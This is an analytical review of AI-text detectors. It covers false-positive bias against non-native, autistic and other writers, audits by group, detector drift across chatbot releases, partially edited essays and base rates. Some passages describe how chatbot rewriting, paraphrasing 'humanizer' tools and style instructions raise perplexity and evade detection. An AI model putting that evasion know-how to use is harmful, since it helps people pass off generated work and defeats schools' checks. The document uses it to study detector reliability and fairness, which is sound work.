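The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023 they ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and were written in 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

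On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5.19 per cent of the American ones. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rates for TOEFL essays ranged from 48 to 76 per cent. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity under GPT-2 XL than the rest.

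The two groups differed in more than their first language. They answered different questions, and the American writers were about 13 years old. The children's spelling mistakes may have raised their essays' perplexity and kept the essays from being flagged.

Liang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, the average false positive rate fell from 61.22 to 11.77 per cent, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When they had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, perplexity fell and the false positive rate rose from 5.19 to 56.65 per cent.

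The first experiment is stronger evidence that plain vocabulary was the problem, because the essays looked more human to the detectors after ChatGPT edited them. In the second, the detectors may have been picking up ChatGPT's style, since it had written part of every essay. But ChatGPT may also have changed other things in the first experiment, such as grammar or length.

Of the seven products, OpenAI's was a trained classifier based on RoBERTa, and GPTZero combined perplexity with supervised training and other methods. The 61.22 per cent figure is therefore not an error rate for a perplexity threshold, although the low scores of the 18 essays suggest that a threshold would have had similar trouble.

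Liang and colleagues also measured perplexity in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the papers' review ratings (p = 0.033).

This is weak evidence of a large gap. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. If the two groups were roughly equal in size, a p-value of 0.035 with so many abstracts implies a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The country where an author works is also a rough guide to their first language, since many non-native speakers work in the United States and Britain.

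### A perplexity threshold on the same essays

Verma and colleagues tested a perplexity threshold on the same 91 TOEFL essays. It classified only 13.2 per cent of them correctly, which means that it flagged 79 of the 91. They also tested it on 1,000 essays from TOEFL11, a collection of university-level exam essays, and 1,000 texts from Lang8, a forum for language learners. On these it was right 98.1 and 98.6 per cent of the time. The false positive rates were:

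| Detector | 91 forum essays | TOEFL11 | Lang8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 86.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| DetectGPT | 36.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Ghostbuster | 25.3% | 0.1% | 4.5% |

The perplexity threshold and the RoBERTa classifier have identical rates on both larger collections, although they work very differently. This may be a coincidence, but a copying error would also explain it, so these rates call for caution.

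If the figures are right, being a non-native speaker is not enough to make a perplexity threshold fail, and something about the 91 essays made them unusually predictable. In the invented example used earlier to compare threshold rules, the largest-gap threshold would flag 87 per cent of a group's essays only if their typical perplexity were about 13, which is about as low as that of the chatbot's essays.

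GPTZero flagged at least 48 per cent of these essays when Liang and colleagues tested it, but only 7.7 per cent when Verma and colleagues tested it later. The essays had been published before the second test, so developers could have adjusted their products to handle them. A good score on these 91 essays is therefore weak evidence that a detector is fair to other learners.

### Why the 91 essays failed

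Verma and colleagues attribute Ghostbuster's drop in accuracy on these essays largely to their short length. The median essay has 104 words, compared with 315 for TOEFL11. But shortness alone cannot explain why the perplexity threshold fails on these essays, because it classified nearly all of the Lang8 texts correctly, and their median length is only 77 words.

The argument is also weak for Ghostbuster. Verma and colleagues compare its accuracy of 74.7 per cent on the 91 essays with F1 scores of 75.6 to 93.1 on other texts of about 100 words. Accuracy on human text and F1 on a mixture of human and chatbot text are different measures, so their similarity is little evidence of the cause.

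The small size of the effect is another problem for this explanation. In the invented example, shortening human essays from 500 tokens to about 140 (roughly 104 words) raises the false positive rate from 1 to about 3 per cent. Short length may still widen an existing difference between writers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

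The writers' first language is not a convincing explanation either. TOEFL11 has equal numbers of essays by speakers of 11 languages, including Chinese, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about 91 by Chinese speakers. The threshold flagged only 19 of the essays sampled. Even if Chinese speakers had written all 19, their false positive rate would have been about 21 per cent, far below 87 per cent.

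The source of the essays may matter more. People may post an essay on a test-preparation forum because it is a good model answer, and candidates may learn stock openings and transitions from such answers. Someone may also have corrected the essays first. TOEFL11 essays come straight from the exam, and Lang8 texts are learners' own attempts, so both probably contain more mistakes, which could offset the effect of simple vocabulary on perplexity. A corrected essay with the same vocabulary would have fewer mistakes to offset that effect.

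Some evidence suggests that correcting a text lowers its perplexity. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents by non-native speakers before and after a native speaker edited them. The documents, mostly academic manuscripts and admission essays, came from a commercial editing service that prohibited its editors from using AI to rewrite text.

Editing made the documents slightly more machine-like as measured by average log-likelihood, which ranks texts the same way perplexity does. The effect was larger in documents that editors had changed more. Park and colleagues rescaled the scores, so the change in loss can only be estimated, at roughly 0.1 for a typical document. In the invented example, lowering a group's average loss by 0.1 would raise its false positive rate from 1 to 2.3 per cent. That increase is far too small to explain the 91 essays by itself.

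Park and colleagues' likelihood detector flagged 99.8 per cent of the unedited documents written before ChatGPT, but this is evidence of a badly placed threshold, not of bias. The detector flagged any text with a loss below 5.0, which is a perplexity of about 148, far above any of HowkGPT's thresholds. Park and colleagues had not calibrated the threshold on human writing, and they had no native speakers' documents for comparison. Binoculars flagged almost none of the same documents.

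Nobody has tested the possible causes separately on the 91 essays. A direct test would compare the forum versions with the writers' uncorrected drafts and with exam essays of the same length on the same questions.

### The reply from ETS

Yang Jiang and three colleagues at ETS, including Hao and Fauss, responded to the charge of bias with a much larger study in 2024, *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*. They used 10,000 human and 10,000 ChatGPT essays on 50 GRE questions. Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) report in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* that the best detector from the 2024 study was nearly 100 per cent accurate on essays held back for testing and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

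Hao cites this result to argue against calls to ban detectors. He notes that Liang and colleagues used a small dataset and argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased. Liang and colleagues themselves called their work a pilot study with relatively small samples.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Liang and colleagues tested existing products on writers for whom they may not have been designed. The ETS team trained and tested its own detectors on essays from the same exam, and combined GPT-2 perplexity with linguistic features such as grammar and usage errors. A classifier trained this way can learn that an essay with low perplexity and many article errors probably came from a learner. A perplexity threshold doesn't take those errors into account, so the GRE result does not show that a threshold would be fair.

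Zu and colleagues provide further evidence that training on the right population helps. They used essays from an English proficiency test, whose takers are presumably mostly learners. The test asks for at least 100 words in 10 minutes, and they requested chatbot essays of 100 to 120 words to match the human ones, so these essays are probably close in length to the 91 from the Chinese forum.

Zu and colleagues' detectors based on perplexity and ten linguistic features wrongly flagged between 14 and 41 of 1,000 human essays, and their detectors based on RoBERTa flagged between 1 and 9. Short essays by learners evidently don't always produce error rates as high as those Liang and colleagues found. But Zu and colleagues did not compare groups of test-takers, and they list fairness between groups as something still to check.

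### What a lower average does to a group

A modest difference in average perplexity can cause a large difference in false positive rates. In the invented example, capping the false positive rate at 1 per cent puts the threshold at a loss of 2.70. If one group of writers has the same spread as the others but a mean loss of 3.0 instead of 3.4 (a typical perplexity of about 20 instead of 30), the threshold is only one standard deviation, or 0.3, below that group's mean. The detector then wrongly flags about 16 per cent of the group's essays.

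Including the group in the comparison sample helps less than it might seem. The table shows three ways to set a 1 per cent cap:

| Human essays used to set the threshold | Threshold (perplexity) | False positive rate, other writers | False positive rate, the group | Chatbot essays caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other writers only | 14.9 | 1.0% | 16% | 75% |
| All writers, a tenth from the group | 13.0 | 0.3% | 7.5% | 42% |
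| The group only | 10.0 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 2% |

In the middle row, the overall false positive rate is exactly 1 per cent, as the school intended. But the group, which makes up a tenth of the writers, receives three-quarters of the false positives. In the last row, the school protects the group fully, but the detector catches almost no chatbot essays.

Separate thresholds for the group and other writers would limit both false positive rates to 1 per cent. However, the detector would then miss 98 per cent of the chatbot essays that members of the group submitted, and the school would have to know which students belonged to the group. The detector would miss so many because the group's perplexity scores overlap more with the chatbot's. Moving the threshold does not change this overlap, which is why the AUC is 0.88 for the group and 0.99 for other writers.

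### Other groups of writers

Autistic writers have reported being falsely accused of using chatbots, and some suspect that their style resembles a chatbot's. Chambers and Kelley tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and general forums with similar kinds of posts. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from the autism forums and 1.5 per cent of the others. With every post cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent.

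The gap was statistically significant, but perplexity does not seem to explain it, because average perplexity was about the same in both sets of posts, or slightly higher in those from the autism forums. A trained classifier can therefore treat groups differently even when their average perplexities match. The result gives no reason to expect the same bias from a perplexity threshold, but it does not rule out that bias, since a threshold flags the lowest scores, and these can differ between groups with equal averages.

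The study has two main weaknesses. The researchers inferred who was autistic from where people posted, and the forums differed in subject. They also included posts written after chatbots became available, so some flags may have been correct.

False accusations may also be more common among some groups of students for reasons unrelated to a detector's score. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey counts accusations, which can come from a teacher's suspicion alone, so it does not show that detectors caused the difference.

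Recent commercial detectors can have very low false positive rates on skilled writers. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. But the passages came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, five from each, so the test provides little evidence about learners or weaker writers. Even for writers like these, 99 people are too few to establish a very low rate, because passages by the same person tend to get similar scores.

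### Formulaic and memorised text

Even skilled writers can be wrongly flagged for some kinds of writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that a 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah found literature reviews particularly prone to false positives, and suggests that their formal, formulaic style resembles a chatbot's. A literature review repeats phrases such as "previous research has shown" and presents its sources in a conventional order. Students who follow these conventions closely may therefore produce writing with lower perplexity than students who ignore them.

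A more extreme case is text the reference model has memorised, because the model may then predict nearly every word, whoever wrote it. For example, GPTZero flagged the United States Constitution. Edward Tian explained to Ars Technica that the text had appeared repeatedly in the training data of many language models, and that these models had learned to produce similar text.

More complex detectors can make the same mistake. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it flagged three. The Constitution scored 0.76, well below the threshold of 0.901 under which Binoculars labels a text as machine-written. Hans and colleagues describe Binoculars as a detector of text that a language model could have generated. The score is accurate in that sense, because a model that has memorised the Constitution could generate it, but the label is wrong about who wrote the text.

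Human writing can get a low perplexity if the reference model was trained on it, as with the US Constitution, and some public essays may also be in a model's training data. An older model such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, cannot have memorised an essay written later, although it may have memorised a passage that the essay quotes. A newer model may have been trained on the old essays in a comparison sample. Those essays' perplexities would then be too low, and a threshold set on them would miss more chatbot essays than necessary.

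### Auditing error rates by group

An audit measures the false positive rate separately for each group of writers. The school first chooses the groups, for example by first language, English proficiency, disability or subject, and then collects held-out essays known to be written by humans. The groups should answer the same questions at similar lengths, or a difference between tasks may look like a difference between writers.

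Next, the school scores every essay with the exact settings it plans to use, and counts the flags in each group. The number of essays it needs depends on the size of the gap it wants to find. These are approximate numbers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap with a standard significance test:

| True false positive rates in the two groups | Essays needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 16% | 60 |
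| 1% and 5% | 300 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

A small audit can therefore find a gap like the one in the invented example, but it will often miss a rate of wrongful flags that is twice as high in one group as in the other. Finding no significant difference between 100 essays from each group is weak evidence that the detector wrongly flags both groups at the same rate. The school should report the range of rates consistent with its counts. If it finds no flags among 100 essays, that range extends to about 3 per cent.

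Comparing the groups' perplexities gives more information than comparing how many essays are flagged, because every essay contributes, not just the few below the threshold. About ten essays from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference between mean losses of 3.4 and 3.0. The lowest perplexities still need a separate check, because those are the essays that get flagged.

If a school makes 20 comparisons between groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about one will look significant by chance even if the detector wrongly flags every group at the same rate. A school that finds an unexpected gap should therefore repeat the test on new essays from that group.

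If the gap remains, the school can look for its cause by changing one thing at a time. It can score the same essays before and after correcting the spelling, cut them all to the same length, or remove quotations and stock phrases. If correcting the spelling brings many more of a group's essays below the threshold, an audit of handwritten exam essays would underestimate the risk of wrongly flagging students in that group who use a spell checker at home.

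## Testing newer chatbots and partly edited essays

A school can measure its false positive rate on human essays alone, so that rate stays the same when a company releases a new chatbot. The share of chatbot essays that the threshold catches may change, because it depends on how well an old reference model predicts the new chatbot's writing and on how much of each essay the chatbot wrote.

### Ten chatbots scored with GPT-2

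Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of GRE essays written by ten models. Seven of the models were from mid-2023 and three were from mid-2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 3. Perplexity was much lower for all ten models than for the human writers, but it was slightly higher for GPT-4o and Gemini than for the older models.

Vocabulary may explain part of that rise. Words averaged 6.1 letters in Gemini's essays and 5.9 in GPT-4o's, compared with 5.6 in GPT-4's and 5.3 in GPT-3.5's. Longer words tend to be rarer and so harder to predict. But word length cannot explain why the human essays had the highest perplexity, because their words averaged only 5.1 letters.

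To test detection, Zhong and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each chatbot with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. Each classifier used 14 numbers: the perplexity of the whole essay, and the mean, median, lowest, highest and nine percentiles of the perplexities of its sentences. The false positive rates below follow from the precision and recall that they report:

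| Chatbot | AUC | Chatbot essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 99.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.997 | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.995 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.960 | 88% | 6% |

These results come from a classifier that uses 14 perplexity features. It can, for example, flag an essay because all its sentences have similar perplexities, even if its overall perplexity is unremarkable. Baidya and colleagues found that variation in perplexity between sentences was one of the most useful features in their own XGBoost classifier. With more than 60 features, that classifier matched trained detectors with AUCs of at least 0.994, while GPT-2 perplexity alone reached about 0.91 on the same kind of ChatGPT answers. A threshold on just one of the 14 features is unlikely to do better than all 14 together, which missed 12 per cent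 of Gemini's essays and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of human ones.

For Gemini and GPT-4o, language features worked better than perplexity. Classifiers that used seven language features, such as grammar errors and word length, were 99.5 per cent accurate on Gemini and 98.8 per cent accurate on GPT-4o, compared with 91 and 97 per cent for the perplexity classifiers. Perplexity features worked better for the other eight models. Gemini and GPT-4o, the hardest models to detect by perplexity in this study, also earned the highest marks from professional GRE raters.

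### Detectors trained on one GPT model

Hao ran a similar test on seven OpenAI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5. Each wrote 400 essays on the same two GRE questions. Hao trained one detector per model on GPT-2 perplexity features, using 300 of that model's essays and 100 human ones. He then tested every detector on essays from all seven models, using the same 100 new human essays each time.

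Each detector trained on one model's essays worked well on that model. The detectors for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini also worked on essays from the other models in that group, with AUCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. They generally did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. The o4-mini detector worked fairly well on GPT-5 essays, as did the GPT-5 detector on o4-mini essays, but both did poorly on essays from the other five models. A detector trained on essays from all seven models worked very well on each model's essays.

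Hao's results do not prove that a fixed perplexity threshold would fail on GPT-5, because the seven detectors must have learned patterns besides overall perplexity. If they had only ranked essays by overall perplexity, with low scores pointing to a chatbot, they would all have had the same AUC on GPT-5's essays regardless of their training data, since AUC does not depend on the cut-off.

The failure of a detector trained on GPT-5's essays to recognise GPT-4's also suggests this. If GPT-5's essays differed from GPT-4's only in having somewhat higher perplexity, that detector should have flagged GPT-4's even more easily, because their perplexity would be further from that of human essays.

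GPT-5's essays may have kept a low overall perplexity while the pattern across their sentences changed, in which case a threshold would still work. Or their overall perplexity may have moved into the human range or above it, in which case a threshold would miss most of them. The pooled detector's success is consistent with both possibilities, because decision trees can flag several separate ranges of perplexity, while a threshold can flag only everything below one value. Comparing the essays' overall perplexities would show which happened, but Hao reports only the classifiers' AUCs.

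### When a chatbot's average rises

The invented example used earlier to compare threshold rules shows how much a modest rise could matter. Human essays keep a mean loss of 3.4, and the threshold stays at a perplexity of 14.9, which wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. Only the chatbot's mean loss changes:

| Chatbot's mean loss | Typical perplexity | AUC | Caught by the old threshold | False positive rate needed to catch 75% |
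|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 13.5 | 0.99 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 2.7 | 14.9 | 0.98 | 51% | 2.3% |
| 2.8 | 16.4 | 0.96 | 26% | 4.8% |
| 2.9 | 18.2 | 0.93 | 9% | 9% |

In the last row, the AUC is still 0.93, which many researchers would call good, but the detector catches only about one chatbot essay in eleven. The detection rate falls steeply because the chatbot essays' scores are close together, so a small shift moves most of them across the threshold.

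Collecting essays from the new chatbot would not improve the detector. The school sets its threshold by capping false positives, which depend only on the human essays, so it would get 14.9 again. To restore the old catch rate, it would have to raise the threshold to about 20, which would wrongly flag 9 per cent of human writers. If the school had started with the looser threshold of 18.3, which flags about 5 per cent of human essays, its catch rate would fall from 98 to 52 per cent.

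The results in *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) suggest that instructions about writing style can raise the perplexity of a chatbot's text without a new release, sometimes to the level of the human writing it imitates, and so make the text harder to detect.

### Models released in 2026

Some recent evidence suggests that the newest chatbots write less predictably than older ones. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared 980 essays by 14 models with 2,934 highly marked essays by American students on the same seven assignments. The nine recent models, which included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all used more rare word sequences than the students did. Older Llama models were closer to the students in this respect.

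Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics, code and reasoning rewards models for packing information into few words. The easiest words to leave out are common ones that a reader could guess, and those words also lower perplexity. In a separate experiment, they trained a model with a penalty for length, and its writing became more compressed and less like human writing. Leaving out predictable words could raise a chatbot's perplexity, but it does not fully explain Hao's results. OpenAI also trained o1 and o3-mini for reasoning, yet their essays resembled GPT-4's in his test.

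Clark and colleagues' measure also differs from GPT-2 perplexity. They used a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it, and took their word statistics for essays from the student corpus. Such a model gives higher probabilities to phrases that students use. GPT-2 was trained on web pages and can use everything earlier in the essay, so it may give the same chatbot essays fairly low perplexity. New releases also don't all change in the same direction. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to reading difficulty.

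*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested detectors on rewrites of 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The rewrites came from 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026. With thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts, four public detectors that had not been trained on these abstracts missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every version. Two of the four, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, use language-model probabilities but not plain perplexity. A rewritten abstract keeps its human author's content, so it may be harder to detect than an essay that a chatbot writes from scratch.

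Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own classifier for each new version, using only earlier versions from the same company, as a school would have to do on the day of a release. The classifiers caught more than 85 per cent of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions tested, but 26.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

Their classifiers did not use perplexity and were tested on abstracts rather than GRE essays, but the results also showed a break at GPT-5, as Hao's did. The break ran in both directions, since classifiers trained on GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites. The change in GPT-5's writing is therefore not limited to perplexity features or to two exam questions. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest that vocabulary may explain the break. The more the word frequencies of two versions differed, the worse a classifier trained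 on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85), although this does not establish the cause.

Pooled training helped less here than in Hao's test. A classifier trained on all 11 versions released before GPT-5 caught only 26.7 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites, so adding more old models to the training data did not make it reliable on the new one. Even after training on all 23 versions, a pooled classifier missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

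Commercial detectors face the same problem. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram after the release of GPT-5.4. Pangram recognised only 34 per cent of that model's texts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's. A version's release date was not significantly linked to how often Pangram missed its text.

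None of these studies measured a GPT-2 perplexity threshold on complete essays by a 2026 chatbot. They do show that the time since a detector's last test is a poor guide to whether it still works, because a new chatbot release may barely affect the detector or may defeat it. A school can easily test a perplexity threshold on a new chatbot by generating some essays and scoring them with its usual settings. If the threshold catches 75 of 100 new essays, the true catch rate probably lies between 66 and 82 per cent, which is precise enough to reveal a large drop like the one in the invented example.

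Human writing can change as well. Ren and colleagues tested a method that estimates the share of machine-written sentences in a collection of texts. Using human abstracts from 2010 as the standard, the method attributed 15.1 per cent of the sentences in 2020 abstracts to language models, though ChatGPT did not yet exist. A school that keeps measuring its false positive rate on old human essays may therefore get a figure that no longer applies to its students. Newer essays would be more representative, but the school would have to supervise the writing to be sure that no student had used a chatbot.

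### Eight levels of student contribution

Many students use a chatbot for only part of the work. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, built the GEDE collection to test detectors on such cases. It contains 916 student essays from an online forum, American schools and British universities, plus more than 12,500 texts that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 wrote or altered. Most are about 300 words long.

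Gehring and Paaßen tested two detectors that are related to perplexity, DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT. DetectGPT calculates this score for a text x:

score = log p(x) − average of log p(altered copies of x)

Perplexity uses only the first term, divided by the number of tokens. The second term adjusts for how probable similar texts are. Two essays with the same perplexity can therefore get different scores if small changes make one much less probable but hardly affect the other. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison but draws alternative tokens for each position from a language model's predictions, which is up to 340 times faster.

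The table shows GEDE's eight levels. For student essays that a chatbot had improved or rewritten, the AUC measures how well the detector separates them from essays that a chatbot wrote from the question alone. For every later level, it measures separation from unaided student essays:

| Level | How the essay was produced | DetectGPT AUC | Fast-DetectGPT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A student wrote it alone | – | – |
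| Improve-Human | A chatbot corrected a student's minor mistakes | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Rewrite-Human | A chatbot rewrote a student's essay | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Summary | A chatbot wrote it from a summary of a student's essay | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Task+Summary | A chatbot wrote it from the summary and the question | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Task | A chatbot wrote it from the question alone | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rewrite-LLM | A second chatbot rewrote a chatbot's essay | 0.94 | 0.97 |
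| Humanize | A paraphrasing program disguised a chatbot's essay | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Both detectors separated unaided student essays from chatbot essays well. Chatbot essays written from a summary of a student's ideas were as easy to detect as those written from the question alone. The detectors respond to wording, so supplying all the ideas barely changes a student's score if the chatbot writes the sentences.

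Student essays with chatbot corrections were harder to classify. DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.931 when separating unaided student essays from all seven other levels combined. Because the levels contain nearly equal numbers of essays, this is roughly the average of seven separate AUCs. Five of them appear in the table, so the other two, for improved and rewritten student essays, must average about 0.86. The same calculation gives about 0.80 for Fast-DetectGPT. In most random pairs, therefore, the detectors rated a student essay that a chatbot had improved or rewritten as more machine-like than an unaided one.

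Whether flagging such an essay is a mistake depends on the school's rules. Gehring and Paaßen recalculated the AUC for increasingly permissive rules, each time counting all permitted essays as human:

| Most chatbot help that the rules allow | DetectGPT AUC | Fast-DetectGPT AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| Correcting mistakes | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| Rewriting the student's text | 0.814 | 0.901 |
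| Writing from a summary | 0.682 | 0.778 |
| Writing from a summary and the question | 0.623 | 0.724 |

A school that allows grammar correction but forbids generated essays needs more from a detector than one that forbids all chatbot help. The first school would also need to include grammar-corrected student essays in its comparison sample. If it set the threshold using only unaided essays, it would not know the false positive rate for students who used the permitted correction.

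### Why light correction lowers perplexity

A chatbot that corrects an essay replaces unlikely tokens with likelier ones. It changes misspelt words to common ones, adds missing articles where GPT-2 gives them a high probability, and rewrites awkward phrases as familiar ones. In one GEDE essay, GPT-4o-mini changed "present" to "provide an overview of". The word "of" is almost certain after "overview", so the edit adds a token with hardly any loss and lowers the average loss.

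Suppose a student's essay has 500 tokens and an average loss of 3.0 per token, which is a perplexity of about 20. A chatbot corrects ten misspellings, and each correction removes one token and lowers the total loss by 8. It also replaces 25 awkward words with more predictable ones, and each replacement lowers the total loss by 4. The average loss becomes (1,500 − 80 − 100) / 490, or 2.69, and the perplexity falls to 14.8. This is just below the invented example's threshold of 14.9, so the essay would be flagged even though the student wrote nearly all of it.

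A chatbot's edits can also raise perplexity, as they did when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in English learners' essays. The net effect depends on whether the chatbot mainly removes odd phrasing or adds less common words.

If the net effect is a fall, even a small one matters. Suppose a chatbot corrects every human essay in the invented example and lowers each one's loss by the same amount, while the threshold stays at 14.9:

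| Fall in loss | Typical perplexity after correction | Corrected essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 27 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 24.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 22 | 9% |

Recent chatbots change text in ways that could either raise or lower its perplexity. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. All three reduced contractions, first-person pronouns and function words such as "the" and "of", and used longer and more varied words. Replacing informal phrasing with standard prose should lower perplexity. But function words are easy to predict, so removing them should raise it, as should a richer vocabulary. Asking the chatbots to preserve the author's voice weakened the stylistic changes by about a third but did not reverse them.

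These are stories rather than essays, and many came from online forums or transcribed speech, where there is more to standardise than in a polished term paper. A school that permits such help would have to score its own students' essays before and after revision to learn which effect is stronger.

Some essays combine whole passages by a student and a chatbot. Because loss is an average over tokens, the essay's loss lies between the two writers' usual losses. In the invented example, an essay that is half by a typical student and half by the chatbot has a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of about 20, so the detector does not flag it. The chatbot would have to write about 87 per cent of the tokens for the essay to fall below the threshold. For a student whose own writing has a loss of 3.0, about 75 per cent would be enough. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation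 in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that, in real texts, machine-edited human writing had perplexities between those of unedited human writing and fully generated text. In that study, the model that produced the text also scored it.

An essay with a perplexity of 20 could therefore have been written by a student with a plain style, written by a more distinctive writer and heavily corrected by a chatbot, or half generated. Scoring each paragraph separately might reveal a sharp change between writers, but scores for such short passages are unreliable.

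Hao knows of no general method that reliably identifies mixed texts, but he describes a partial exception for tests with a small, fixed set of questions. The testing organisation generates perhaps 200 chatbot essays for each question and searches a submitted essay for passages that closely match them. This can find generated sentences in an otherwise human essay, whatever the essay's overall perplexity. It is less likely to find a chatbot's corrections to a student's own sentences, because those sentences would have no close match in the generated essays.

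## Deciding what a flag can support

When a detector flags an essay, the school wants to know how likely it is that a chatbot wrote it. The school cannot work this out from the false positive rate alone, because that rate covers only human-written essays. It also needs the base rate, which is the share of submitted essays that are chatbot-written.

### How the base rate changes a flag

In the invented example used earlier to compare threshold rules, a threshold with a 1 per cent false positive rate catches 75 per cent of chatbot essays, and one with a 5 per cent rate catches 98 per cent. With 1,000 essays, the two thresholds give these results:

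| Chatbot essays among the 1,000 | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 375 | 5 | 99% |
| 500 | 5% | 490 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 75 | 9 | 89% |
| 100 | 5% | 98 | 45 | 69% |
| 20 | 1% | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |

If nobody had used a chatbot, every flag would be wrong. More generally, the share of flags that are correct falls as chatbot use becomes rarer, because there are fewer chatbot essays to catch and more human essays to flag by mistake.

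The same calculation is easier to reuse in the form of odds:

odds after a flag = (chatbot essays / human essays) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

With the 1 per cent threshold, a chatbot-written essay is 75 times as likely to be flagged as a human-written one, so a flag raises the odds that an essay is chatbot-written from 1:9 to 75:9, or a probability of 89 per cent. With the 5 per cent threshold, the ratio is only about 20. For the hypothetical group of writers with a 16 per cent false positive rate, it is below 5, so at the same base rate only about a third of their flags would be correct.

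Schools rarely know their base rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) estimated one from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that prohibited chatbot use. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56 per cent of applicants. It had flagged virtually none before ChatGPT, so most of these flags are probably right. Each applicant wrote five essays, and in the two previous years, applicants with any flagged essay had an average of 2.32 flagged. If that average held in 2025, GPTZero flagged about 26 per cent of all essays. The base rate in a supervised exam should be much lower.

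Even a low false positive rate produces many wrong flags at a large university. Washington State University's detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The university estimated that a 1 per cent false positive rate would mean almost 1,500 wrong flags. At that rate, a student who submits 40 essays during a degree would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors were independent. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on students who write in a predictable style.

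### Why a perplexity score is not a probability of cheating

A perplexity of 14 measures only how well GPT-2 predicted an essay. To work out the probability that a chatbot wrote it, the school has to know how common that score is among human essays and among chatbot essays, and what share of all the essays chatbots wrote. In the invented example, a score of 14 is about 48 times as common among chatbot essays as among human ones. The probability is then 84 per cent if chatbots wrote 10 per cent of the essays, but only 50 per cent if they wrote 2 per cent.

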